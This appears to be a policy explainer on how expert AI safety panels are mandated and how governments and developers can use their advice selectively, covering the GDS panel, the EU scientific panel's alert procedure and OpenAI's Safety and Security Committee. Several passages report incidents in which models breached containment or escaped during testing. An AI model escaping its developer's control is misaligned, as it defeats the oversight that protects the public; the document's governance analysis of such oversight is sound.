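# Protecting expert AI safety panels from selective use by governments and developers

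## What expert safety panels do and how their advice is misused

An expert safety panel is a group of specialists that a government body or company appoints to advise on safety decisions but not to make them. The body that appoints the panel and receives its advice is the panel's sponsor. The sponsor sets the panel's questions, powers, access, budget and term in a document known as the mandate, which officials often call the terms of reference.

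Governments have long taken scientific advice from expert panels on medicines, food and the environment. By the mid-2010s Britain had more than seventy specialist scientific committees, and the United States and Japan had hundreds. Panels on artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. Britain's Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, and the British government's panel on AI in public services met for the first time in March 2026.

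An expert panel can give its sponsor knowledge that the sponsor's own staff lack. It can also give the sponsor credibility, because people may trust a decision more if independent experts have looked at it. But the sponsor can gain that credibility without using the knowledge.

### How a panel differs from other safety bodies

An expert safety panel can recommend actions but, unlike a regulator, cannot order them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has been able to demand technical documentation from developers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies that ignore the Act's transparency rules risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

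An auditor checks a particular system or organisation against a standard and signs a finding. In AI, this profession is still forming. techUK, the trade association of British technology companies, describes AI assurance in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* as evaluating, measuring and communicating whether systems behave safely, fairly and as intended. It acknowledges that people who do this work have no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The British government launched a consortium in June 2026 to build up the profession, and its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Auditors also depend on their clients, who usually choose and pay them. But auditors have a standard to test against, whereas sponsors tend to convene expert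 panels on questions that have no standard yet.

A model-testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, runs experiments on AI models to measure, for instance, how often a model helps with a dangerous request. An expert panel may judge what those measurements imply, but it rarely has its own laboratory.

A company's board makes decisions and is legally responsible for them. The distinction between a board and an expert safety panel is less clear at OpenAI, where a four-person Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a new system, according to Fortune (2025).

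### A scale of powers

Panels differ in what they can do when their sponsor does not want to listen. The least powerful panels advise when the sponsor asks. New Zealand's Government Chief Digital Officer, for example, sets the direction of the country's AI Expert Advisory Panel and may commission its members to analyse a topic or review an agency's work.

A panel that can advise on its own initiative as well as on request can raise dangers that its sponsor has overlooked or would prefer not to hear about. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds digital services for central government, has an advisory panel that draws up its own work programme. Under the panel's terms of reference, GDS's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), the programme is subject to discussion with a minister. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European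 Commission, works on request or on its own initiative. Its latest advice on AI, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, came out in November 2026.

A panel has the power to publish only if it can do so against its sponsor's wishes. The Ministry of Defence puts the minutes of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel online, including *Minutes* (2025) from a December meeting that the ministry's own Chief Scientific Adviser chaired. This is welcome, but the ministry publishes them voluntarily and could stop.

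A panel with the power to require an answer can make its sponsor reply by a set date and, in the stronger form of this power, give reasons. Parliamentary committees work similarly but rely on publicity instead of a formal duty to reply. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and about a conflict of interest at a public research funder. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish both the letter and his response. Among AI panels, the EU's scientific panel comes closest to having the power to require an answer, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to act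 on an alert from the panel.

A panel with the power to delay can make the sponsor wait, perhaps until test results arrive. A body with the power to block shares in the decision, so it is no longer a panel in the strict sense. The table includes OpenAI's committee only to mark the top of the scale. The committee's chair testified in court that it had delayed releases, according to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026).

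| Body | Highest power | Limit or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Expert Advisory Panel, New Zealand | Advise when asked | The sponsor sets its direction | Government Chief Digital Officer |
| AI Ethics Advisory Panel, UK defence | Advise, scrutinise and challenge | A senior official chairs it; it has no authority to decide | Ministry of Defence |
| Responsible AI Advisory Panel, UK | Advise unasked | A minister discusses its programme and receives its final report | Government Digital Service |
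| European Group on Ethics | Advise unasked, with publication in practice | The Commission remains free to decide | Ethics Advice Mechanism |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Require a decision on its alerts | No stated duty to give reasons for closing an alert | European Commission |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Block | Part of OpenAI's governance, so not strictly a panel | Fortune |

A panel higher on the scale does not necessarily have more influence. A willing sponsor may follow all the advice of a panel with no powers, and sponsors will take much more care over who sits on a panel that can block. A panel that blocks is also answerable for all the losses the delay causes, including those its members know little about.

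### Override and selective use

An override is a sponsor's decision that goes against the panel's advice. Selective use is asking for, publishing, citing or following only the advice that suits the sponsor. Critics of a sponsor often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose a ministry plans to launch a chatbot for people who claim benefits, and appoints a panel to advise on it. The panel recommends against the launch. The minister overrides the panel openly. She publishes the whole report and explains that she is launching the chatbot anyway because the current telephone line leaves half of all callers without an answer.

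A ministry can use a panel's advice selectively even when it follows that advice in full. Suppose the panel supports the launch on condition that staff check every claim the chatbot rejects, and the ministry launches and checks them all. But the ministry had told the panel not to review privacy, because an internal memo had already warned of privacy problems, and it now cites the panel's support whenever a journalist asks about privacy.

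Selective use takes at least seven forms, and the same imaginary ministry can supply an example of each:

- Narrowing the question: the ministry asks whether the chatbot's answers are accurate, and leaves out whether claimants can reach a human being.
- Choosing the panel: it appoints eight people who have built such chatbots and nobody who has worked with claimants.
- Withholding a report: the panel finds that one answer in ten is wrong, and the ministry keeps the finding to itself until after the launch.
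- Quoting a conclusion without its caveat: the panel writes that the chatbot is safe if staff check its refusals, and the press release has the panel calling it safe.
- Citing consultation as endorsement: the minister tells parliament that she consulted leading experts, and omits that they opposed her.
- Asking after the decision: the ministry signs the contract in March and convenes the panel in April.
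- Dissolving the panel: a critical interim report arrives in autumn, and the ministry lets the panel's term run out at Christmas.

Almost every practice on this list can have a legitimate reason. A sponsor may narrow a question to keep a panel within its competence, or withhold a report because it contains instructions for defeating a safeguard. Members may leave because their terms have ended, and a panel may close because it has finished its work. A single instance is therefore weak evidence of misuse. A better test is whether the sponsor would have done the same if the advice had gone the other way. A ministry that publishes favourable reports within a week and holds unfavourable ones for security review fails that test, even if each review had a plausible reason.

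Outsiders can apply the test only to what they can see. Anyone who has both a panel's report and the sponsor's account of it can spot a missing caveat, and readers who know the subject well can tell from a published mandate that the panel's question was too narrow. If the sponsor never mentions the report, outsiders have nothing to compare. The known cases of selective use therefore probably overrepresent the clumsier forms, which are easier to detect.

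### Why sponsors need the freedom to override

The case for letting decision-makers override a panel starts from the fact that voters can remove a government but not a panel. If the panel's advice were binding, the minister would have to answer for decisions made by people who answer to nobody. Company directors are in a comparable position, because they cannot discharge their legal duties by pointing to an adviser. New Zealand's Government Chief Digital Officer states plainly that the public service's adoption of AI will reflect the views of the government and the officer, "and not those of the individual panel members". This disclaimer also helps the members, since a government that has issued it would struggle to present them later as backers of its policy.

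A decision about an AI system can also have consequences outside the panel's expertise, since people who study the harms of a system often know less about the harms of doing without it. In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), the panel's chair, Jeni Tennison, lists effectiveness, equity, security, resilience, environmental sustainability, democratic legitimacy and value for money among the aspects of responsible AI. There is no expert formula for weighing these against each other. Tennison has seen tools that could shorten waiting times and help people whose first language is not English, but she also warns that inaccurate AI-generated advice harms the citizens who follow it and erodes trust in public services. An expert in evaluation may be able to estimate the error rate, but how many errors to accept for shorter waiting times is a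 political choice, so a minister who chooses differently from the panel has not necessarily got the science wrong.

Experts can also be mistaken, as British advisers were in 1989 when they judged BSE (mad cow disease) unlikely to harm people. In AI, they often have limited evidence. Tennison describes how hard it is to test what large language models produce, especially where public bodies lack collections of queries with known good and bad answers. If a panel's advice were binding, its sponsor would have to follow it even when it was wrong. This supports letting sponsors disagree, but it gives no reason to expect them to be right, because limited evidence should lower their confidence as much as the panel's.

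These arguments are about who decides, and none of them depends on keeping the advice from the public. The argument from responsibility works only if the public knows the advice, because voters cannot hold a minister to account for rejecting advice they have never seen. A minister who claims expert support for a decision the experts opposed also shifts the blame back onto people whom nobody can vote out. Similarly, a minister who thinks shorter queues outweigh the errors can say so in public and let others check the calculation.

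A sponsor could object that publishing a panel's advice has drawbacks. Because a published "no" is harder to override, a sponsor may ask fewer questions or appoint less critical members. Members may soften a draft that they know reporters will read. Some reports also contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

These drawbacks are real and justify private drafts, some delay, and redaction (removing passages before a reader sees the document), but they do not justify misdescribing the advice. A sponsor that has to withhold a report can almost always still say truthfully that the report exists, that the panel disagreed, and, in general terms, why the text must stay closed. So although the duty not to hide advice has exceptions, it is hard to think of one to the duty not to misdescribe it.

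### The Government Digital Service panel

The GDS panel is almost purely advisory. Under its terms of reference, it is an informal stakeholder group whose advice does not bind the government, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and its ministers have discretion over implementing its recommendations. Members are unpaid and give one or two hours a month. The full panel meets at least once a quarter, and six external members make a quorum.

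Under its terms, the panel was expected to have between eight and twelve members. The Government Digital Service's membership page, *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, now lists an independent chair and fourteen external members, including professors of machine learning and AI, a policy lead from the Trades Union Congress, the head of responsible AI at a bank and the founder of the parenting site Mumsnet. Ministers and senior officials attend the meetings.

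The panel has considerable access for a body without powers. It may review government AI projects in detail up to the classification OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and the minister may ask project teams to bring it their problems. But projects do not routinely have to submit to review.

The panel spent its first meeting, on 2 March 2026, on priorities and ways of working, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026), published two months later. In June it examined Gov Voice, which explores generative voice AI for government call centres, after two subgroups worked with the project team. Members pressed for measures of public trust and user outcomes alongside efficiency. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026) covers the topics of that discussion but contains no list of recommendations and no government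 reply, so outside readers cannot tell whether the Gov Voice team changed anything as a result.

Tennison calls the panel a pilot and writes that it "is not a governance body" and cannot give assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly. She adds that its members lack deep expertise on some topics and cannot represent every community affected by AI in public services. It is useful for a chair to put these limits on record early, because an official who later cited the panel's involvement as proof that a tool is safe would be contradicting her.

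She does not complain of misuse in her account, but it appeared on the sponsor's own blog after two meetings, so it is weak evidence either way. The terms of reference are more informative because they show how much depends on the sponsor's goodwill. The government invites the members, a minister has a say in the work programme, and the panel's secretariat has a DSIT address. After a year the minister receives a recommendation on whether the panel should continue, so a minister who no longer wanted it could let it end without dismissing anyone.

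Goodwill also depends on the individuals in post, who change. The panel's terms named Feryal Clark as the minister who would attend, but Ian Murray attended the first meeting. In September 2026, Onwurah addressed a letter to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests that the department named in the terms may no longer exist in the same form.

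Still, a project team may be more willing to show unfinished work to advisers who cannot stop it, and early advice is easier to follow than late advice. Tennison reports that the panel is already offering early challenge to Gov Voice and to programmes on AI tutoring for school pupils. A formal power to delay might push the panel's involvement towards the end of each project, when the team has least room to change course. The pilot could test this if somebody records which advice the teams took and which they refused.

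Tennison says the panel is working towards a "final independent report". The first year ends in March 2027, and the report will then go to the minister. Under the terms, the minister may publish it, respond to it, or do neither.

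## Writing the mandate

A sponsor normally writes the mandate before it appoints anyone, so the panel's members have no part in the drafting. Their one chance to influence it is to ask for changes before they accept, which a sponsor that wants well-known names will find awkward to refuse. The clauses most worth arguing over are those that settle what happens when the sponsor and the panel want different things.

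### Questions and inquiries

The sponsor can set the panel's question alone, agree it with the panel, or leave it to the panel. A sponsor that sets the question alone gets advice on the decision it faces, and gets it sooner. But it can leave out the awkward part of the question, as the imaginary ministry did with its chatbot. A panel that sets its own question avoids this problem, but it may spend six months on a question that isn't relevant to any decision being made.

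The sponsor and the panel could compromise by agreeing on the question together, though much depends on who negotiates it. At the European Group on Ethics, a secretariat that also liaises with Commission policymakers works out what a request needs before the group starts drafting, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism. This probably saves the group much wasted work, but it lets staff close to the sponsor shape the question. A simple safeguard is to let the sponsor draft the question, give the panel a fortnight to propose changes, and print both versions in the final report if they cannot agree. This would not disadvantage a sponsor with a good reason for asking a narrow question.

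The mandate should also specify whether the panel may start its own inquiries into dangers the sponsor has overlooked. Sponsors tend to worry that members will pursue their own research interests at the sponsor's expense, which is a fair worry with a panel of academics. Requiring the sponsor's consent for each inquiry would address this, but it would also remove most of the right's value, because the sponsor could refuse. It works better to limit the time the panel spends on these inquiries. For example, the panel could spend up to a fifth of its working days on subjects it chooses, provided a majority of members votes for each one.

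### Triggers and timing

A trigger is an event that obliges the sponsor to consult the panel. The Government Digital Service panel has no trigger. That suits a panel meant to help willing teams, but it also means a team with something to hide will not consult it.

A calendar trigger, such as a quarterly review, is hard to skip but isn't timed to decisions. An event trigger, such as a model release, brings in the panel when a decision is being made, provided everyone agrees on what counts as a release. A threshold trigger brings in the panel when a system scores above a set level on, say, a test of hacking skill, so the panel doesn't have to review routine cases. However, the sponsor's own staff usually do the measuring, and a system can be dangerous in a way that nobody measured.

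For AI models, an event trigger is probably the best default, with thresholds used only to add cases. The main objection is that developers change their models often, and a panel that has to examine every change will start approving them unread. Some exemption for minor changes is therefore unavoidable. The mandate should name the person who grants it, because consultation becomes voluntary again if the project team can exempt itself.

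The mandate also needs to set how long before a decision the sponsor must consult the panel. A phrase like "in good time" lets the sponsor convene the panel after signing the contract. A fixed period, such as fifteen working days, prevents this only if the mandate also defines when the period starts. If the sponsor can start it before supplying the important documents, the panel will be left reading them in the last two days, but if the panel can declare the file incomplete as often as it likes, it can stall indefinitely. A fair rule is to let the chair pause the period once, with a list of what is missing.

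If a sponsor consults the panel very early, the system may change after the review. The sponsor could then truthfully cite advice on a version it never released. To prevent this, the mandate can require the sponsor to return to the panel if it later removes a safeguard or gives the system new abilities.

### Delay, staff and money

If a panel cannot delay a launch, its advice may arrive after the launch has happened. The mildest remedy is a standstill, which requires the sponsor to wait until the panel reports or the review period ends. The sponsor still makes the decision, and the panel cannot block the launch indefinitely by working slowly. A stronger version lets the panel extend the wait until the sponsor makes particular changes. A full veto gives the most protection against a reckless sponsor, but it makes the panel responsible for the decision, with the drawbacks described earlier.

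Sponsors can reasonably object even to a standstill when delay is dangerous. If a developer finds that its chatbot gives lethal medical advice, the repair should not have to wait fifteen days. The mandate can let a named senior official lift the standstill in writing in an emergency, provided the official tells the panel within two days. It should also limit how long the exception lasts, or sponsors will soon invoke it because of competitive pressure.

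Control of staff attracts less attention than the power to delay, but it may matter as much. Staff prepare the papers, draft the minutes and arrange the meetings, so they decide much of what part-time members see. Officials seconded from the sponsor know where the documents are and often have security clearance, but they may be reluctant to circulate a paper that embarrasses their department because it could harm their careers. An independent secretariat avoids this conflict but costs more and has to negotiate for everything it needs. A reasonable minimum for a small panel is one staff member whom the chair appoints and assesses.

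If the sponsor approves each expense, it can prevent an inquiry by refusing to fund it. A fixed annual budget that the panel can spend without permission protects its right to start inquiries, and the sponsor can still audit the spending afterwards.

### Amendment and termination

First mandates usually contain mistakes, so a sponsor needs a way to correct them. But if the sponsor can amend the mandate at will, it can also remove a power shortly before the panel uses it. Requiring the panel's consent would prevent that, but would also let members block changes to an arrangement that no longer works. Public notice is less restrictive. The sponsor publishes the proposed change, together with the panel's comments, thirty days before it takes effect, and no change applies to a review that has already begun.

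A mandate set in legislation is harder to alter and much harder to abolish. It is also slow to correct, which is a problem in a field where the terminology keeps changing. Legislators can get some protection and some flexibility by putting the panel's existence and main powers in a law and its procedures in rules that officials can amend.

A mandate can let the panel lapse unless the sponsor renews it, or keep the panel running until the sponsor closes it. Automatic expiry ends panels that have outlived their purpose, but it also lets a sponsor quietly drop a panel that is critical of it. Automatic expiry is safer if the panel may finish and deliver any report it has already started.

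### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has used this two-layer design. The European Parliament and the Council provided for the scientific panel in Article 68 of the AI Act, and the Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation 2025/454. The Commission therefore cannot abolish the panel by itself, but it can revise the detailed rules through a procedure that involves a committee of member states.

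Under Article 68, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the panel alerts the AI Office to systemic risks (broadly, large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models), advises on how to classify and evaluate models, and supports national market surveillance authorities that ask for help. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 but did not appoint the sixty members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two months later.

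Members serve renewable two-year terms and must not seek or take instructions from anyone. During their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also publish declarations of interest. These rules mainly protect the panel from companies, and it is much less independent of the Commission, its sponsor.

The Commission selects the members and appoints the chair after the panel votes on a recommendation. It also chooses which members work on each task, in consultation with the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The ban on taking instructions covers instructions from the Commission too, but a sponsor with this much control over staffing can usually influence the panel without giving any.

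The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Article 90* and the implementing regulation:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They may do so at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. They check that they have grounds. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train it.
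3. They write up the facts and their reasons, and name a point of contact at the company.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which on a panel of sixty means thirty-one.
5. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office provides.
6. The AI Office evaluates the alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
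7. The AI Office either uses its enforcement powers or closes the alert. Before it uses them, it must inform the AI Board, a separate advisory body under the Act.
8. If the AI Office acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads the work) and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

The Commission must therefore consider an alert and reach a decision, but it does not have to use its powers, because Article 90 provides only that it "may". The regulation also does not limit how often the AI Office can ask for more information, so a determined official could put off the deadline for months by keeping an alert incomplete.

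The regulation does not explicitly require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, which is odd because it requires them in two less serious matters. The Office must tell the panel why if it refuses the panel's request to obtain information from a company, and it must tell a national authority why if it turns down that authority's request for the panel's help. The drafters may have wanted to protect confidential investigations, but a short private explanation to the panel would not endanger those.

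The payment rules are a further weakness. Under the regulation, the European Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not entitled to payment, so they do the panel's most independent work for free. Members can in principle hold public hearings, but three of them must request one, the chair must be willing to pass the request on and the secretariat must organise the event.

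Article 68, Article 90 and the regulation also do not oblige the AI Office to consult the panel before classifying a model or deciding whether to investigate a company. The closest they come to this is the final step of the alert procedure, which applies only after the panel has raised the matter itself and the AI Office has agreed to act.

In its first six months the panel seems to have worked mostly through cooperation. The European Commission reports on the panel's page that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result, according to the Commission's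 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account, from 25 November, mentions no qualified alert.

The absence of an alert is not necessarily a bad sign. An official who is already investigating does not need a formal warning, and the panel may have achieved more by helping to write the questions than it would have by issuing an alert. But the AI Office chose to involve the panel, so the procedure will not be properly tested until a case arises in which the Office would prefer not to act.

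The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the panel's remit. The investigation has raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act does not cover them, the AI Office could close even a well-founded alert from the panel about an unreleased model for lack of jurisdiction.

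### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Unlike the EU panel, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three members also sit on OpenAI's board, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024.

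The committee's position was written into legal agreements in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can pursue a public mission alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for accepting the change. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He may be right, but the agreements also made it harder for OpenAI to take those powers away.

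Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general receives a copy of that contract and of any material amendment. On safety and security questions, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

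Under the memorandum, the committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit. OpenAI uses these thresholds to decide which models need stronger safeguards, and without this provision a manager could argue that the committee has no authority to stop a model that scores below them. Any mandate that combines measured thresholds with expert judgement should include a similar provision.

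Kolter must stay off the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Delaware's conditions, which overlap with California's, require at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's other members may still sit on both boards, so most of the people who can stop a release may also be responsible for the company's commercial success.

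The protection against amendment is limited. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change in control of the company. For material changes to the committee's authority, it must give only "advance notice" of unspecified length. The memorandum does not expressly let the attorney general veto such a change, though he could take a dispute to court. Neither side can terminate the agreement without the other's consent.

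Staffing is better protected, at least on paper. The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. But the memorandum reserves none of these resources for the committee. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

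Other observers disagreed about how much the arrangement would change. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the arrangement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. His objection is hard to answer from the documents, since the committee's powers depend on directors being willing to use them.

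OpenAI's pauses in 2026 do not provide that evidence, because managers can pause their own projects, and a pause alone does not show whether the committee ordered it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The company suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

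The committee clearly has the power to stop a release. Its authority over training is less explicit, because the memorandum covers oversight of "model development" but mentions the power to halt only for releases. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. He later testified that it had delayed some, but this does not establish who decided on the pauses of 2026. Each time OpenAI stops or delays a model, it could state which body made the decision without disclosing anything sensitive.

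### How a review gets skipped

The memorandum refers to a board resolution of September 2024 and to "current practice", but it does not list the events that bring a model before OpenAI's committee. The history of the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had earlier set up together to review models before release, suggests why this omission could matter. People connected with OpenAI have since described several occasions when a review by that board did not happen or nearly did not.

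The best-established case comes from Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), in The New York Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests involved OpenAI's models, then confirmed that some users had received results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Although this is a press account, Microsoft's admission is strong evidence because it went against the company's own interest.

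A vague trigger fails to catch events such as a test on a small number of users. The engineers may honestly have regarded the test as part of development, while a safety reviewer would point out that members of the public were using the model.

Keach Hagey describes a different problem in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. By her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. This account was not given under oath, and it comes from a period when Altman and some of the directors were falling out.

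Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony about a related dispute in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had said a new model did not need to go before the board, but that the company's senior lawyer gave her a different account when she checked. Her account carries more weight than an anonymous briefing because she gave it under oath, but it is still one person's recollection of a private conversation.

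Whoever was right, the question should not have depended on a conversation. If a written rule had required a lawyer to sign each exemption and send the board a copy, Murati could have checked whether one existed. Such a rule would make it much harder for an executive to pass off avoiding a review as a misunderstanding, though it would not stop one determined to avoid it.

### Arrangements without a trigger

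Some bodies have no trigger because they do not advise on particular decisions. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Governments nominate the members of its expert advisory panel, but the panel only gives the chair technical feedback. Bengio and the writing team decide what goes into the report.

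This reverses the usual arrangement, in which experts advise and officials control the final text. It protects the report well against governments that want to remove an inconvenient finding, but in exchange, no government has to act on the result. The report does not recommend particular policies, so a minister can welcome it without changing any policy. This trade-off is sensible for a survey of evidence, but it would be a poor model for a panel whose job is to advise on whether to release a system.

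The White House accord of September 2026 relies instead on commitments from the companies. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

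None of its elements is an expert panel. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but that is little help if the controls are too weak, and a board committee consists of people who already share responsibility for the company. A signatory that wanted to go further could give outside experts a mandate of their own and publish it, which would at least let others check whether the signatory had kept its word.

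### A sample trigger clause

A developer that wanted to sound committed without binding itself might write:

> The Company will consult the Panel in a timely manner before major deployments of advanced models, where appropriate.

This clause gives the company several ways to avoid meaningful consultation. It can call a deployment minor or a model less than advanced, consult the panel only the evening before deployment, or decide that consultation is not appropriate. The clause does not specify who makes these judgements or set any consequence for getting them wrong.

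A repaired version is longer:

> 1. The Company must consult the Panel before it (a) gives anyone outside its staff access to a new model, including in a limited test, or (b) lets a new model act on computer systems outside a closed test environment.
> 2. The Company must also consult the Panel before it removes a safeguard from a released model or gives that model new tools.
> 3. The Company must wait until the Panel has advised or fifteen working days have passed since the Panel received the file. The chair may pause this period once, for up to ten working days, by listing what is missing.
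> 4. Only the General Counsel may exempt a minor change, and must send the chair written reasons before the change takes effect.
> 5. The Company may give up to fifty outside safety testers early access under contract, and must send their results to the Panel.
> 6. The Company may repair an urgent safety fault at once, but must inform the Panel within two working days.
> 7. If the Company breaches this clause, it must withdraw the access or change in question until it has consulted the Panel.

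Under paragraph 1(a), Microsoft's test in India would have needed a review no matter how few people took part. Paragraph 1(b) covers a model that can reach outside systems while its developer is still testing it, a situation that has caused doubt about the AI Act. The exception for safety testers is necessary because the panel would otherwise have to advise before anyone outside the company had examined the model.

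The numbers are guesses, and fifteen days would be burdensome for a developer that releases something every week. It could reasonably negotiate a shorter period for models that differ little from ones the panel has already seen. It would have much less reason to resist paragraph 4, because complying takes the General Counsel a few minutes.

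## Choosing members and protecting them from removal

A sponsor that agrees to a strong mandate for its panel can still weaken the panel by appointing people who will never use their powers, or by removing those who do. The sponsor should set the rules for appointment and dismissal before anyone knows what the panel will say, because any later change will look like a response to the panel's advice.

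### Nomination and balance

The quickest way to fill a panel is to invite people directly, as the British government did for the Government Digital Service panel. Direct invitations can reach experts who would not answer an advertisement, but they also let the sponsor leave out known critics without having to reject them. An open call produces a list of applicants, which makes omissions easier to notice, though the sponsor still chooses from the list. The sponsor can instead let outside bodies, such as a national academy or a trade union, each choose a member. The sponsor then has no control over who is chosen, but the nominees may feel obliged to give the opinion their nominators want.

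For most panels, an open call with published criteria and a shortlist drawn up by outsiders is probably worth the extra two or three months. The sponsor can still make the final choice, and should give reasons if it appoints someone not on the shortlist.

A panel needs a balance of expertise, and sometimes a balance of interests. The imaginary ministry's chatbot panel would need an expert who can test language models and another who knows what happens to a claimant when a payment stops. A delegate from the company that sells the chatbot, or from a claimants' union, would be there to defend an interest. If the mandate doesn't label each seat as expert or delegate, the sponsor can misclassify members in either direction, counting a lobbyist as an expert or dismissing an expert as a lobbyist. Delegates can be useful in discussing what the system should do, but there seems to be little reason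 for them to vote on its error rate.

### Experts who work for developers

Most people who know how developers train and test the most capable models work for developers. They have seen failed experiments and internal results that an academic may never hear about. A panel without them may ask the wrong questions and accept misleading answers, but including them may mean asking members to judge their own employer or its main competitor. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector insight while avoiding conflicts of interest, which is the right aim but doesn't make it easier to decide whether to include developers' employees.

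A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could affect, or appear to affect, a member's judgement. Appearances matter because allegations of conflict or bias can undermine even a fully competent panel, as the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* notes. A sponsor that dislikes a report could use such an allegation to discredit it.

The strictest rule excludes anyone who works for a developer, as the EU does for its scientific panel. Employment is easy to check, but people who don't work for a developer can still have a stake in one. A professor may hold shares in a developer, depend on it for free computing time, or hope to work there next year. A former employee's shares may be worth more than a current employee's salary. A ban on employees therefore also needs a rule on financial interests.

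A panel that excludes developers' staff can recover much of the lost knowledge by questioning them as witnesses and asking them to leave before it deliberates. It will still miss some mistakes that an insider reading every draft would notice but nobody thought to ask about. Sending the factual passages to developers for correction, and publishing the corrections they request, would help catch these. Excluding staff but hearing them as witnesses seems the better choice for a panel that judges particular models, while a panel that surveys research in general can more easily tolerate a few industry members.

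### Pay, declarations and recusal

Unpaid membership favours people whose employers will cover their time, usually large companies and wealthy universities, so it does not guarantee independence. A benefits adviser or a freelance researcher may be unable to afford to serve. A modest daily fee, fixed in the panel's mandate and the same for everyone, allows more people to serve without making them dependent on the sponsor.

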